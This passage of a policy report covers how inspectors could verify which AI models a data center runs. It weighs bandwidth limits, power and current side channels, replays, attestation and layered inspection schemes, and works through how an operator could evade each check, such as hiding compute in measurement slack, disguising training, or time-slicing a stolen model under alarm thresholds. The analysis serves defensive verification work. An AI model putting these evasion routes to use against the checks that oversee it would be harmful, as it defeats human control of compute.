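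Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as indicators of use, not as proof against a determined opponent. They leave the choice of thresholds to later work and report no false-alarm or miss rates. They ran their experiments on single GPUs, so the results don't show how the tests would perform on a model spread across a rack.

### Limiting the links between groups of chips

An agreement could make idle capacity less useful instead of looking for it. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Special networking equipment could enforce these limits on existing chips. Inspectors would confirm the limits through visits and security cameras, without access to the operator's code.

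Such limits hinder training because groups that train a model together have to keep combining what each has learned. In the standard method, every group calculates a gradient, a list of small corrections with one number for each weight, and the groups combine their lists after each step. For a terabyte of weights, the list is also about a terabyte if it uses the same number format. Serving text takes far less traffic. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip and 200 bytes per token, a group of 128 chips sends out about 410 megabits a second, so inspectors might set the limit at 500. Sending one gradient at that speed would take

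$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{5 \times 10^{8}\ \text{bits per second}} = 16{,}000\ \text{seconds}$$

or about four and a half hours. A training run with 10,000 steps would spend about five years waiting for its gradients.

The limit would barely affect a stolen model that only serves text, because its weights would fit inside one group and only its tokens would have to leave. If the 200 diverted accelerators formed two groups and sent 4 bytes per token, each group would use a little over 6 megabits a second, less than 2% of the allowance.

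The limit could slow time-slicing, however. If the servers had no drives of their own, loading a terabyte of stolen weights into a group would also take four and a half hours, so an operator could not swap in a second model to run for 29 minutes a day. It would have to keep both models in memory, where the inspector's block of random data could leave no room for the second. An honest operator updating its registered model would face the same delay.

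Scher and Thiergart consider bandwidth limits one of the more promising near-term ways to rule out large training runs, but they also see drawbacks. Limits that leave only enough bandwidth for text might prevent a company from serving images or video, while looser limits could let weights or gradients through. Changes in training methods could also make the limits less effective, for example if developers learned to train with smaller or less frequent exchanges between groups of chips. Limits between groups also can't stop an operator from fine-tuning a model within one group.

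*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a stricter limit that would apply only to traffic the declared work doesn't explain, enforced with network taps and random checks of the outputs. The more accurately a permitted computation predicts each recorded token, the less capacity remains for sending out the results of hidden work. This would make it much harder to sell millions of the stolen model's answers, but not to send out a short list of security holes.

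## Reading workloads from electrical power

A workload that appears in no record and sends almost no data out of the building still uses electricity. Inspectors could measure that electricity use with a power meter on the cable that feeds a rack, or with a current probe, a loop that clips around the cable and detects the current's magnetic field. Neither instrument runs the operator's software or depends on keys that Nvidia or Huawei put into a chip. Inspectors could fit both to existing data centers and seal them against tampering.

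Accelerators also measure their own power, temperature and memory use. These on-chip counters are easy to read, but the operator's software reads them and could send inspectors old data.

Every operation uses some energy, so a data center's total energy use sets an upper limit on how much computation it could have done. Moment-to-moment changes in its power draw give inspectors clues about what kind of work it was doing.

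### How much hidden computation a meter can't exclude

The power a chip draws is the energy per operation times the number of operations a second, plus an overhead for things like idle circuits and cooling. If every operation took the same energy, inspectors could calculate the total number of operations from the meter reading and subtract the declared ones. But *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* shows that energy per operation varies widely, for four reasons:

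- Number format: arithmetic on 32-bit numbers uses more circuitry than arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. On an Nvidia A100, the most expensive format took 13.5 times as much energy per operation as the cheapest.
- The numbers themselves: a circuit uses energy when its transistors switch, and multiplying by zero switches few of them. Changing the numbers changed the energy by a factor of about 1.9.
- Where the data is: reading a number from the main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as reading it from memory on the chip. This made only a 4% difference in the test, which did many operations for each number it fetched.
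- Voltage: energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. The researchers couldn't control the chip's clock, which sets the voltage, so they estimated a factor of about 1.5.

The operator controls all four factors, and a meter can't separate their effects. The A100 used between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, so 100 joules could power anywhere from 5 trillion to 127 trillion operations.

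An operator can exploit this even if replays confirm all the declared work and its number format. It does the declared work as cheaply as it can. The inspectors don't know what the work really cost, so they have to accept any total up to the most that an honest run could have used. The operator spends the difference on hidden work, which also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The largest hidden computation that the meter can't exclude, as a share of the chip's capacity, is therefore the smaller of two limits:

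$$\beta = \min\left[\frac{h\,(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}}) + \Delta P_0 / F}{r_{\text{hidden}}},\ (1-h)\,\gamma\right]$$

Here $h$ is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, $r_{\text{high}}$ and $r_{\text{low}}$ are the most and least energy that a declared operation could use, and $r_{\text{hidden}}$ is the least energy that a hidden operation could use. $\Delta P_0$ is the uncertainty in the overhead power, $F$ is the chip's peak speed in the declared number format, and $\gamma$ is how many times faster the chip runs in the hidden work's format than in the declared one.

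For declared work in 16-bit numbers on the A100, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. Hidden work in 8-bit numbers could take as little as 0.51. The overhead was uncertain by 41.2 watts, and the chip's peak speed is 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or twice that for 8-bit ones. The worst case comes when the declared work uses 42% of capacity:

$$\frac{0.42 \times 1.09 + 0.13}{0.51} \approx 1.16 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.58 \times 2 = 1.16$$

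The meter therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because capacity is counted in 16-bit operations, and the chip does 8-bit operations twice as fast. The figure would be lower if the chip had less declared work, because less energy would be available to mask hidden work, or if it had more, because less time would be left for it.

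The calculation assumes that the operator can reach every favourable extreme at once, which may be impossible. To find out how much work an operator could actually hide, the researchers ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy on a second A100. One job in each pair did only its declared arithmetic, on numbers that take a lot of energy to multiply. The other did the same amount of declared arithmetic on numbers that take less energy, and used the energy saved for hidden 8-bit work. Every job with hidden work would have passed the inspectors' test, and the largest amount hidden was equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, as long as the measured ranges are wide enough.

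Inspectors can narrow the range if they know more. The researchers add three conditions, one after another:

| What inspectors also know or assume | Largest hidden work the meter can't exclude |
|---|---|
| Only that the declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work takes, from re-running it on their own hardware | 0.34 |
| The hidden work resembles real language-model layers, not multiplication by zeros | 0.071 |
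| The chip was never cold and idle during the measurement | 0.059 |

Re-running the work helps only if inspectors know the clock speed of the operator's chips. Otherwise the operator can change the voltage, and the limit stays at about 1. No deployed method gives a trusted clock reading, though the researchers suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock's radio signal. The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 is based on tests of one layer of an open model, Pythia, processing real text. Each operation in those tests took at least 2.53 picojoules, about five times the 0.51 for multiplying zeros.

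Even a limit of 0.059 is too loose for the hypothetical data center. If the result for one chip held across the site, hidden work equal to the full output of 590 accelerators could go undetected, and the operator is diverting only 200. About 70% of the 0.059 comes from uncertainty about the overhead, so a trusted measurement of the overhead alone would lower the limit to about 0.030.

A real limit would probably be looser. The researchers used the A100's own energy counter, whereas a meter on the power feed would also include cooling and power conversion. They have no formula for a whole site, where the operator can choose how to spread declared work over thousands of chips. Their main test also kept the arithmetic circuits busy, but generating text depends mostly on memory speed. They expect where the data is stored to matter much more for such work, so a chatbot's energy per operation might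 vary more than these figures suggest.

The bound does have one advantage over the other power studies, because it counts operations whatever their purpose and so applies to a stolen model answering questions as well as to hidden training.

### Classifiers trained on labelled examples

Most research on the pattern of power use tries to detect training. One approach is to record many known workloads, label each recording and train a classifier on them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clipped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and took about ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that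 were not in its training data.

In each training step, the chip runs the model forward over some text, works backwards to calculate corrections, and then updates the weights. Memory speed probably limits the update more than arithmetic does, so the current drops and changes its pattern. During inference, the chip only runs the model forward.

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways, such as slowing it down or mixing it with decoy inference. The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three, and it detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. It detected the remaining disguise 48% to 88% of the time. That disguise trains only a small adapter and hides each update in a long stream of inference, so the update takes up about 1% of the recording. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in current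 during an update raised the rate to at least 98%.

On-chip counters can work almost as well if inspectors can trust them. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of these counters once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, their classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the other workloads as training.

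They also ran five rounds in which they invented new disguises and then retrained the classifier to recognise them. In the last round, the attackers could study the classifier. After retraining, it caught all the disguises it had been shown, but only 43% to 87% of new attacks of this kind. Disguises that spread training over several GPUs failed almost completely, because traffic between the chips revealed them.

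All of these results assume that the operator can't alter the counters. Rahman and Tajdari write that ensuring this would require a protected way to read the counters, signed messages to the inspectors, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe doesn't depend on this assumption because the inspector owns the probe, but it needs access to the cables of each monitored GPU.

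Rahman and Tajdari think detection has a lasting advantage over evasion because of the energy training needs. Working backwards through a model takes about twice as much computation as running it forward, so training on a text takes about three times as much energy as reading it. An operator can spread that energy use out or train less, but can't train without it. Swapping one chatbot for another of the same size doesn't create a similar difference in energy use.

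### Comparing a chip with recordings of its declared work

A classifier learns what forbidden work looks like, usually on the inspectors' own chips. The alternative is to record the permitted work on the operator's chips and raise an alarm at anything else. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, published in November 2026, Tom Kimpson tested this kind of signature check on one H200, with 23.4 hours of recordings from a current probe. It works as follows:

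1. Inspectors record the declared work over several days: reading prompts, writing answers and idling.
2. A program learns what these recordings have in common and scores how unusual any new five-second stretch of current is.
3. Inspectors set the alarm threshold with separate recordings of declared work, so that 5% of them exceed it.
4. During monitoring, an alarm starts when three of five successive stretches, each beginning a second after the last, exceed the threshold.

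The program never received an example of training, but it flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained hidden training, including training that ran as a second process alongside the declared inference.

Kimpson also ran the check continuously over a day of recordings in which training alternated with declared inference. The check detected all 188 complete training episodes, which lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. In 47 of them, an alarm was already on when the training began. For the others, the median delay before an alarm was 3.0 seconds.

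One false alarm occurred in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated text for less than half an hour. No false alarms occurred while it was generating text, but with so little data, the true rate during generation could be as high as about six an hour.

At one false alarm per 8.8 chip-hours, the hypothetical data center, which runs 240,000 chip-hours a day, would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. That rate is imprecise because it comes from a single alarm, but inspectors would clearly need a stricter rule or a second, automatic test before investigating anything in person.

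The signature check has a clear advantage over a classifier that inspectors trained elsewhere. Kimpson trained two classifiers on Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and tested them on his own. The one trained on disguises caught the hidden training but also labelled every recording of prompt reading as training. The other rarely made that mistake but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. Different equipment settings in the two sets of recordings may explain part of the failure. A classifier trained on the monitored GPU itself did almost as well as the signature check.

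The check depends entirely on the reference recordings. If inspectors forget to record part of the declared work, they will probably notice, because the alarm will sound whenever that work runs. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. But if the operator runs hidden work while the inspectors make their recordings, the check may treat that work as normal and raise no alarm when it runs later.

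Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings. Later they could run undeclared work of their own to confirm that the check still flags it, but this test is useful only if their work resembles what the operator might hide, because a faulty check can catch obvious training and still miss a subtler kind. The recordings would also have to cover more than one session. In one of Kimpson's experiments, a check that used one day's recordings as its reference flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

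### The rhythm of training at the site's meter

Both kinds of check have so far used a probe or counter for each GPU. A meter on the cable that supplies the whole building would be much simpler to install and guard. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector designed for such a meter.

When many GPUs train one model together, they all compute at the same time and then all exchange results, about once a second. The site's power rises and falls with this cycle. A slow chip or a congested cable delays every GPU, so the cycle's frequency drifts, and a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. The detector therefore uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that tracks a signal as its frequency changes. It needs only two power readings a second.

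In simulations, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of the eight ways the researchers tried to hide the rhythm, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle succeeded, hiding up to 73% of five-minute stretches. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, training with this variation needed 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same quality.

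These figures come from simulated power data. Other work with a regular cycle can also trigger the detector. In the simulation, the hidden training run took up 90% of the peak power of all the AI work on the site, so the paper's results provide little evidence about a small run on 200 of 10,000 accelerators.

A stolen model that answers questions would not trigger this detector, because Kimpson and colleagues treat inference as permitted background activity and look for training. They model the power used to generate text as irregular noise, since the mix of requests changes at every step. A second model serving other users would add more noise of the same kind.

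### Hidden inference among authorized inference

None of these studies tested whether power or current can reveal an unauthorized model when its answers are mixed with those of an authorized one. The table shows what each study used as inference and how its method would treat a stolen model's output.

| Study | Sensor | Inference in the experiments | How it would treat a stolen model's inference |
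|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on one GPU | 17 models reading text but not writing any | As inference, the same as declared work |
| Rahman and Tajdari | On-chip counters | 40 workloads in a single category | As inference, the same as declared work |
| *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* | Current probe on one GPU | One small model reading and writing text | As undeclared, but only if its current looks different |
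| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter for a whole site | Irregular background noise | As part of the background |

Of the four checks, only the signature check could work in principle, because it tests whether the work matches the declaration, not whether it is training. Kimpson examined how specific the signatures are, but only by comparing declared work with training and non-AI work. Even in that comparison, the scores overlapped slightly. On the program's scale of unusualness, declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and everything else scored between 0.66 and 0.71. All the inference came from one model, so there was no second served model to compare it with. That model had 168 million parameters, making it thousands of times smaller than a frontier model.

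One of Kimpson's results suggests that the check can distinguish some kinds of inference. When he left prompt reading out of the reference, the check flagged all prompt reading, even though the same model was reading the prompts and writing the output. The two tasks load the chip differently because arithmetic limits the speed of reading and memory limits the speed of writing. But a stolen model would also read and write, so its current could look much the same as the registered model's.

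Better evidence that power can distinguish models comes from research on spying. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla et al., 2025) showed that a customer renting part of a GPU could learn about another customer's model from the chip's power and temperature readings. The researchers took 120-second recordings of eight language models and eight image models running on an Nvidia A40, a data-center GPU. Larger models generally drew more power. A program trained on these recordings identified a language model's family with 95% accuracy and an image model's family with about 91%. Average accuracy stayed above 89% when other programs were also running on the GPU.

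This shows that the structure of a model affects its power use, but the program only had to choose from families it already knew. Each model also ran under controlled conditions, starting from the same temperature. Inspectors would not have recordings of the stolen model's power use, and the operator could change how the model runs.

Power readings also reveal a model's structure, such as the number of layers, but not its weights. If the stolen model had the same structure as the registered one, the chip would do the same arithmetic in the same order on different numbers. The numbers affect energy use, but the factor of 1.9 measured on the A100 came from artificial extremes such as all zeros, and two trained models would probably differ far less. A registered model that the operator had fine-tuned for a banned purpose would be especially hard to detect this way.

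Rahman and Tajdari describe another system, WAVE, that distinguishes families of inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy. It uses detailed performance counters inside the chip, which slow the work down by 1,200% to 5,300%, so inspectors couldn't run it continuously. Like the other counters, these come from hardware the operator controls.

On-chip power readings may conflict with attestation. When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia, the company replied that operators should turn the readings off for sensitive uses such as confidential computing. Current methods of proving which weights a server has loaded depend on confidential computing. An external probe would still work, but it might reveal the structure of the operator's models to a rival government. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies that recovered even weights from physical measurements of chips. Operators might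 therefore insist on keeping the raw recordings on site and giving inspectors only the alarms.

Even 29 minutes a day on each accelerator in the hypothetical data center would be plenty of time for a signature check, which detected training episodes as short as five seconds. It would be harder to tell the stolen model apart from ordinary changes in the declared service. A real chatbot service receives short and long prompts, has busy and quiet hours, and may run several registered models. Inspectors would have to include all of this in the reference, and each addition would widen the range of current that the check accepts, so a second model might fit inside it.

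The missing experiment would not need new equipment, because Amodo already hosts an H200 with current probes, which both Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson used. Researchers could serve one model under changing demand, switch to a second model at random times, and count the switches the check detects and the changes in demand it wrongly flags as switches. They would also have to let attackers adjust the second model's batch sizes and pauses to imitate the first, as Rahman and Tajdari let attackers study their classifier.

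## Combining the checks into an inspection scheme

Replays can expose false records but not missing ones, and nobody has yet shown that power readings can distinguish one served model from another. Inspectors would therefore need to combine several checks. The four main designs for doing so differ mostly in how much they rely on the chips, on the equipment around them and on people.

### Four designs

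Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the accelerators. Two use equipment outside them: network taps, and sensors such as power meters combined with replays on trusted machines. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer has a method for every subgoal, so in principle it could verify an agreement alone, with the others as backup.

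The layers that depend on people are closest to ready. Employees could confidentially read some of their company's declarations and regularly meet inspectors in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited on GPT-4 and 1,254 on Google's Gemini, so a secret project of that size would have many potential informants.

Rewards might encourage whistleblowers to come forward. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people received a total of $83 million for exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds. But running a finished model takes far fewer people than training one, and Baker and colleagues doubt that these layers would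 reliably catch a small deployment.

They expect operators to be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Precise monitoring might also require a tap or sensor for every accelerator, or millions of devices worldwide. One per rack would be cheaper but would leave larger margins of error.

Scher and Thiergart list mechanisms to choose from rather than proposing a single scheme. They mainly argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors who don't trust the chips to report their own location can visit the site, count a random sample and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a register of chips and their owners in under a year. They estimate two to five years for the main version of FlexHEG, a secure processor that would work alongside an accelerator. They have little confidence in most of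 their estimates, which assume political will on the scale of the US response to the 9/11 attacks.

One suggestion for rules on inference is to keep a model's weights from leaving a data center and then monitor that data center closely. This could protect registered models from theft, but it would not help with weights that have already been stolen.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover it. One of their schemes puts narrow-purpose verification devices in data centers and adds a separate data center, verified by both sides, that can check computations without revealing them. They think nobody could verify rules on data-center computation today, but about five years of serious effort would probably make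 it possible. Satellite images and intelligence would still be useful, though mainly for showing how much computing or power capacity a country is building.

Cankaya's design combines hashes from network taps, random replays in a sealed room and, optionally, memory challenges. Most of the parts are on the market. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. These are requirements rather than forecasts, and Amodo's ratings suggest that the engineering is far from ready.

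| Design | Main checks | Readiness and cost | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Chip features, taps, sensors with replays, whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Staff-based layers soon, technical ones after much more research; perhaps one device per accelerator | Interviews, contact with informants, searches for tampering |
| Scher and Thiergart | Chip register, site visits, replays, bandwidth limits, FlexHEG | Visits now; most other mechanisms need years of research | Counting chips, maintaining cameras, guarding the supply chain |
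| Harack and colleagues | Verification devices and a shared data center | About five years of serious effort and major investment | Confirming that both sides can trust the shared data center |
| Cankaya | Taps, replays in a sealed room, optional memory challenges | Target of weeks or months, at under 10% of the hardware's cost | Guarding each site and examining samples of the equipment |

Research funding has been small compared with these ambitions. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and funders announced a further $2–10 million in 2025 for governance features in hardware.

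### Trusting the chip or guarding the building

The designs differ on whether inspectors should ever rely on the operator's own accelerators. The argument for relying on them is that a chip has direct access to its own code and data, which Baker and colleagues think could eventually give on-chip checks the smallest margin of error. These checks could also cover work that never leaves a rack, which taps at the site boundary miss.

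Cankaya recommends that researchers give very low priority to building processors that two rival governments could both trust, partly because an attacker can hide a flaw so well. Researchers have created malicious circuits by changing only the dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves. This adds no components and leaves the layout unchanged, so inspectors who compared a chip with its published design would probably find nothing wrong. Cankaya's scheme avoids the problem by requiring joint trust only in simple parts such as glass splitters.

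The security record of existing chips mostly supports the sceptics. An expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every hardware security module (a chip dedicated to protecting keys) they had obtained. Nvidia also had no programme that paid outsiders for finding flaws. But iPhones show that sustained effort can help. Users often defeated secure boot in the early 2010s, whereas by 2024 the publicly known methods worked only on phones that hadn't been updated for years.

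However, Apple was defending its phones against their owners, whereas under an international agreement the chip's manufacturer might be helping the operator. Much of the dispute therefore depends on who the opponent is. If a company runs stolen weights without its government's knowledge, attestation from an independent chip vendor would be strong evidence. That evidence would be much weaker if the government could order the vendor to hand over its keys.

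Someone would have to guard the building for as long as the agreement lasts, and Cankaya suggests using guards from diverse backgrounds who also watch one another. The most revealing taps would sit so close to the accelerators that manufacturers would have to redesign their hardware, which would cause some of the same delays and supplier problems as on-chip checks.

Taps and guards look like the better choice for the next few years because engineers can add them to existing sites. Operators could also turn on attestation where their chips support it, so that a cheater would have to defeat it as well. The two sides would have to agree to leave traffic on the tapped links unencrypted, so that confidential computing doesn't make the recordings unreadable.

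### The 2% diversion under a layered scheme

Suppose inspectors at the hypothetical data center tap the site boundary and the storage links, replay 150 samples a day, wipe the machines' memory every month and demand attestations at ten random times a day. They also have current probes and contacts among the staff. The operator diverts 2% of capacity to the stolen model, first by substitution and then by time-slicing.

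| Check | Substitution: 2% of records are false | Time-slicing: 2% of chip time is unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| Replays of tapped traffic | About a 95% chance of detection each day | Nothing to replay unless answers leave in bulk |
| Random attestation demands | Can catch it if the chips are sound | Can catch it if the chips are sound |
| Storage taps and memory wipes | Operator has to explain how the weights came in | Operator has to explain how the weights came in |
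| Count of chip-hours | No gap | Gap of 4,800 hours a day, hidden by normal idle time |
| Random data in idle memory | Little use, because the operator declares the chips busy | Leaves little room for a model on machines declared idle |
| Current probes | Untested for telling two served models apart | Untested for telling two served models apart |
| Queries from outside | Can catch it only if customers receive the stolen model's answers | No use |
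| Staff reports | Possible, but few people need to know | Possible, but few people need to know |

Substitution is the worse choice for the operator. If replays detect every false record, the operator has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of going a week undetected, even if all the other checks fail.

If the operator uses time-slicing, the replays always pass. The taps would still expose the operator if it sold the stolen model's answers in bulk, but a few short reports a day could probably go undetected. Inspectors would then depend on attestation, storage taps, wipes and informants, each of which has a known weakness.

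Inspectors need several different checks, because repeating one does not fix its weaknesses. If the operator had broken the attestation, all 300 attestations demanded in a month would pass. Wasil and colleagues compare combining methods to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another.

Some invented figures show how much this depends on the holes being in different places. Suppose the operator has a 50% chance of defeating attestation, a 70% chance of getting the weights past the taps and wipes, and a 90% chance that nobody talks. If these are independent, the chance of cheating undetected is

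$$0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \approx 0.32$$

so inspectors have about a 68% chance of catching it, compared with 50% from attestation alone. Now suppose that bribing the guards would let the operator both tamper with the chips and bypass the taps, and that the bribe has a 70% chance of working. The chance of detection falls to 37%. Inspectors would gain more from separate teams guarding the chips and the taps than from another sensor in the care of the same guards.

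### After an alarm

Each added check also brings false alarms. If five independent checks each had a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, an honest site would set off at least one on about 18 days a year. If inspectors acted only when two checks agreed, they would act against an honest site about once in three years. But time-slicing might set off only one check, so a two-alarm rule could miss it. A better rule would let one alarm trigger a low-effort response and keep drastic steps for stronger evidence.

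Baker and colleagues suggest a series of responses, each costlier than the last:

1. Inspectors ask for an explanation. A standing commission of experts from both sides could handle these requests, as in arms control.
2. They concentrate their checks on the suspect servers, hours or employees.
3. They use more intrusive methods. The replay might release more than a pass or fail, and people might read the records, starting with the operator's own staff.
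4. They demand that the operator switch off some or all of its accelerators during the investigation.
5. The other governments impose a partial penalty, so that the operator can't profit from a long series of ambiguous violations.

Suppose three of Monday's 150 replays fail. If an honest answer has a 0.01% chance of failing and failures are independent, an honest site would have a day this bad about once every 5,000 years. That all but rules out bad luck, but a software bug at an honest site could still make many answers fail together.

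Inspectors could then take more samples from the same servers. If those servers run the stolen model full-time, nearly all of the new samples should fail. If every server takes a turn running it, the failures should cluster in the same 29 minutes. An operator that blames a bug should be able to supply the faulty software, and inspectors can check whether the registered model running on that software produces the recorded answers. If the bug is real, exact replay should usually reproduce them token for token.

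Time-slicing shows up as missed attestation deadlines rather than as a false record. A server that misses a deadline might be running a stolen model, or it might have crashed, so the two sides need to agree in advance on how many misses to tolerate. At ten demands a day, or 3,650 a year, a site whose honest servers miss one in 1,000 will average under four misses a year. If servers also miss every demand that arrives during the hidden work, the total will be over 70. With a limit of ten, an honest site would have roughly a 0.1% chance of exceeding it in a year, while the cheating site would typically exceed it within two months.

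The operator can also use the limit to work out how many accelerators it can divert without exceeding it on average. If it diverted about 17 of the 10,000 accelerators instead of 200, it would average the permitted ten misses. Governments would have to decide whether a stolen model running at that scale is dangerous enough to justify more demands or a stricter limit.

Inspectors could also abuse the process. A government that wanted to see a rival's code could keep raising alarms until it reached the stage where people read the records. Both sides should therefore be able to recalculate any result that justifies more intrusive checks, as they can with the hashes from the taps.

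The company that owns the data center might not be the violator, because a cloud customer could be running the stolen model with or without the provider's knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers and host governments to report violations, which they should usually notice before foreign inspectors do. Whether a provider reported its customer would also be evidence of whether it was an accomplice.

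### Precedents in arms control

Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and checked every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This is the closest precedent for taps at a site's boundary, though a stolen model, unlike a missile, can be used without leaving the site.

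In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international institution 47% of the time. Such institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries inspecting each other did. The data cover what governments agreed to, not how well the inspections worked.

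An agreement between the United States and China alone would fit the first pattern. An agreement among more countries would probably need an international body, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose creating one for AI, modelled partly on the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Baker and colleagues note that operators might worry less about a third party stealing their secrets. But a third party would take longer to set up and would lack the major powers' intelligence services. They mention a compromise in which a national inspection office hires citizens of other countries to interview staff.

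Some treaties let a member demand a challenge inspection of a suspect site. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say countries have tended not to use this right when the suspected violator had a powerful ally. They therefore want anomalies in computing activity to trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. The eleventh missed attestation in a year could be such a trigger, but the signature check on electric current would produce far too many false alarms to be one.

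The treaty data include ten clauses that forbid interference with the other side's satellites and similar surveillance, and seven that forbid concealment, all in treaties between two countries. A similar clause for AI might need to exempt the radio noise that Cankaya proposes using to stop servers from leaking data, because the noise could also block legitimate surveillance.

Staffing an AI inspectorate would be harder than staffing earlier inspectorates. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspection procedures would also need frequent revision, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

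### Current law and diplomacy

Official steps taken by late 2026 fall far short of any of these designs. The US–China dialogue on AI has no verification mechanisms, and the two presidents' later understanding concerns human involvement in military decisions, not which models a data center runs.

National and EU rules cover only parts of the problem. An inspector can't tell from China's register of generative AI services which weights are on the servers. Scher and Thiergart list the European Union's AI Act among the regulations that include outside evaluations of models. But an evaluation covers only the model that the developer submits, so inspectors would still need to check that a data center later loads the same weights.

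US export controls restrict where advanced AI chips may go. Baker and colleagues argue that reliable checks on how buyers use the chips could replace some country-wide bans, which might increase American companies' sales. Chip companies could therefore have a commercial reason to support verification even without a treaty. Baker and colleagues also propose starting with pilot projects, run through voluntary company commitments or with government AI safety institutes.

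Harack and colleagues think countries could already verify some more modest agreements, such as sharing knowledge about AI risks or pooling resources for a common project. The US–China dialogue could therefore produce a verifiable agreement years before inspectors can check which weights a data center is running.
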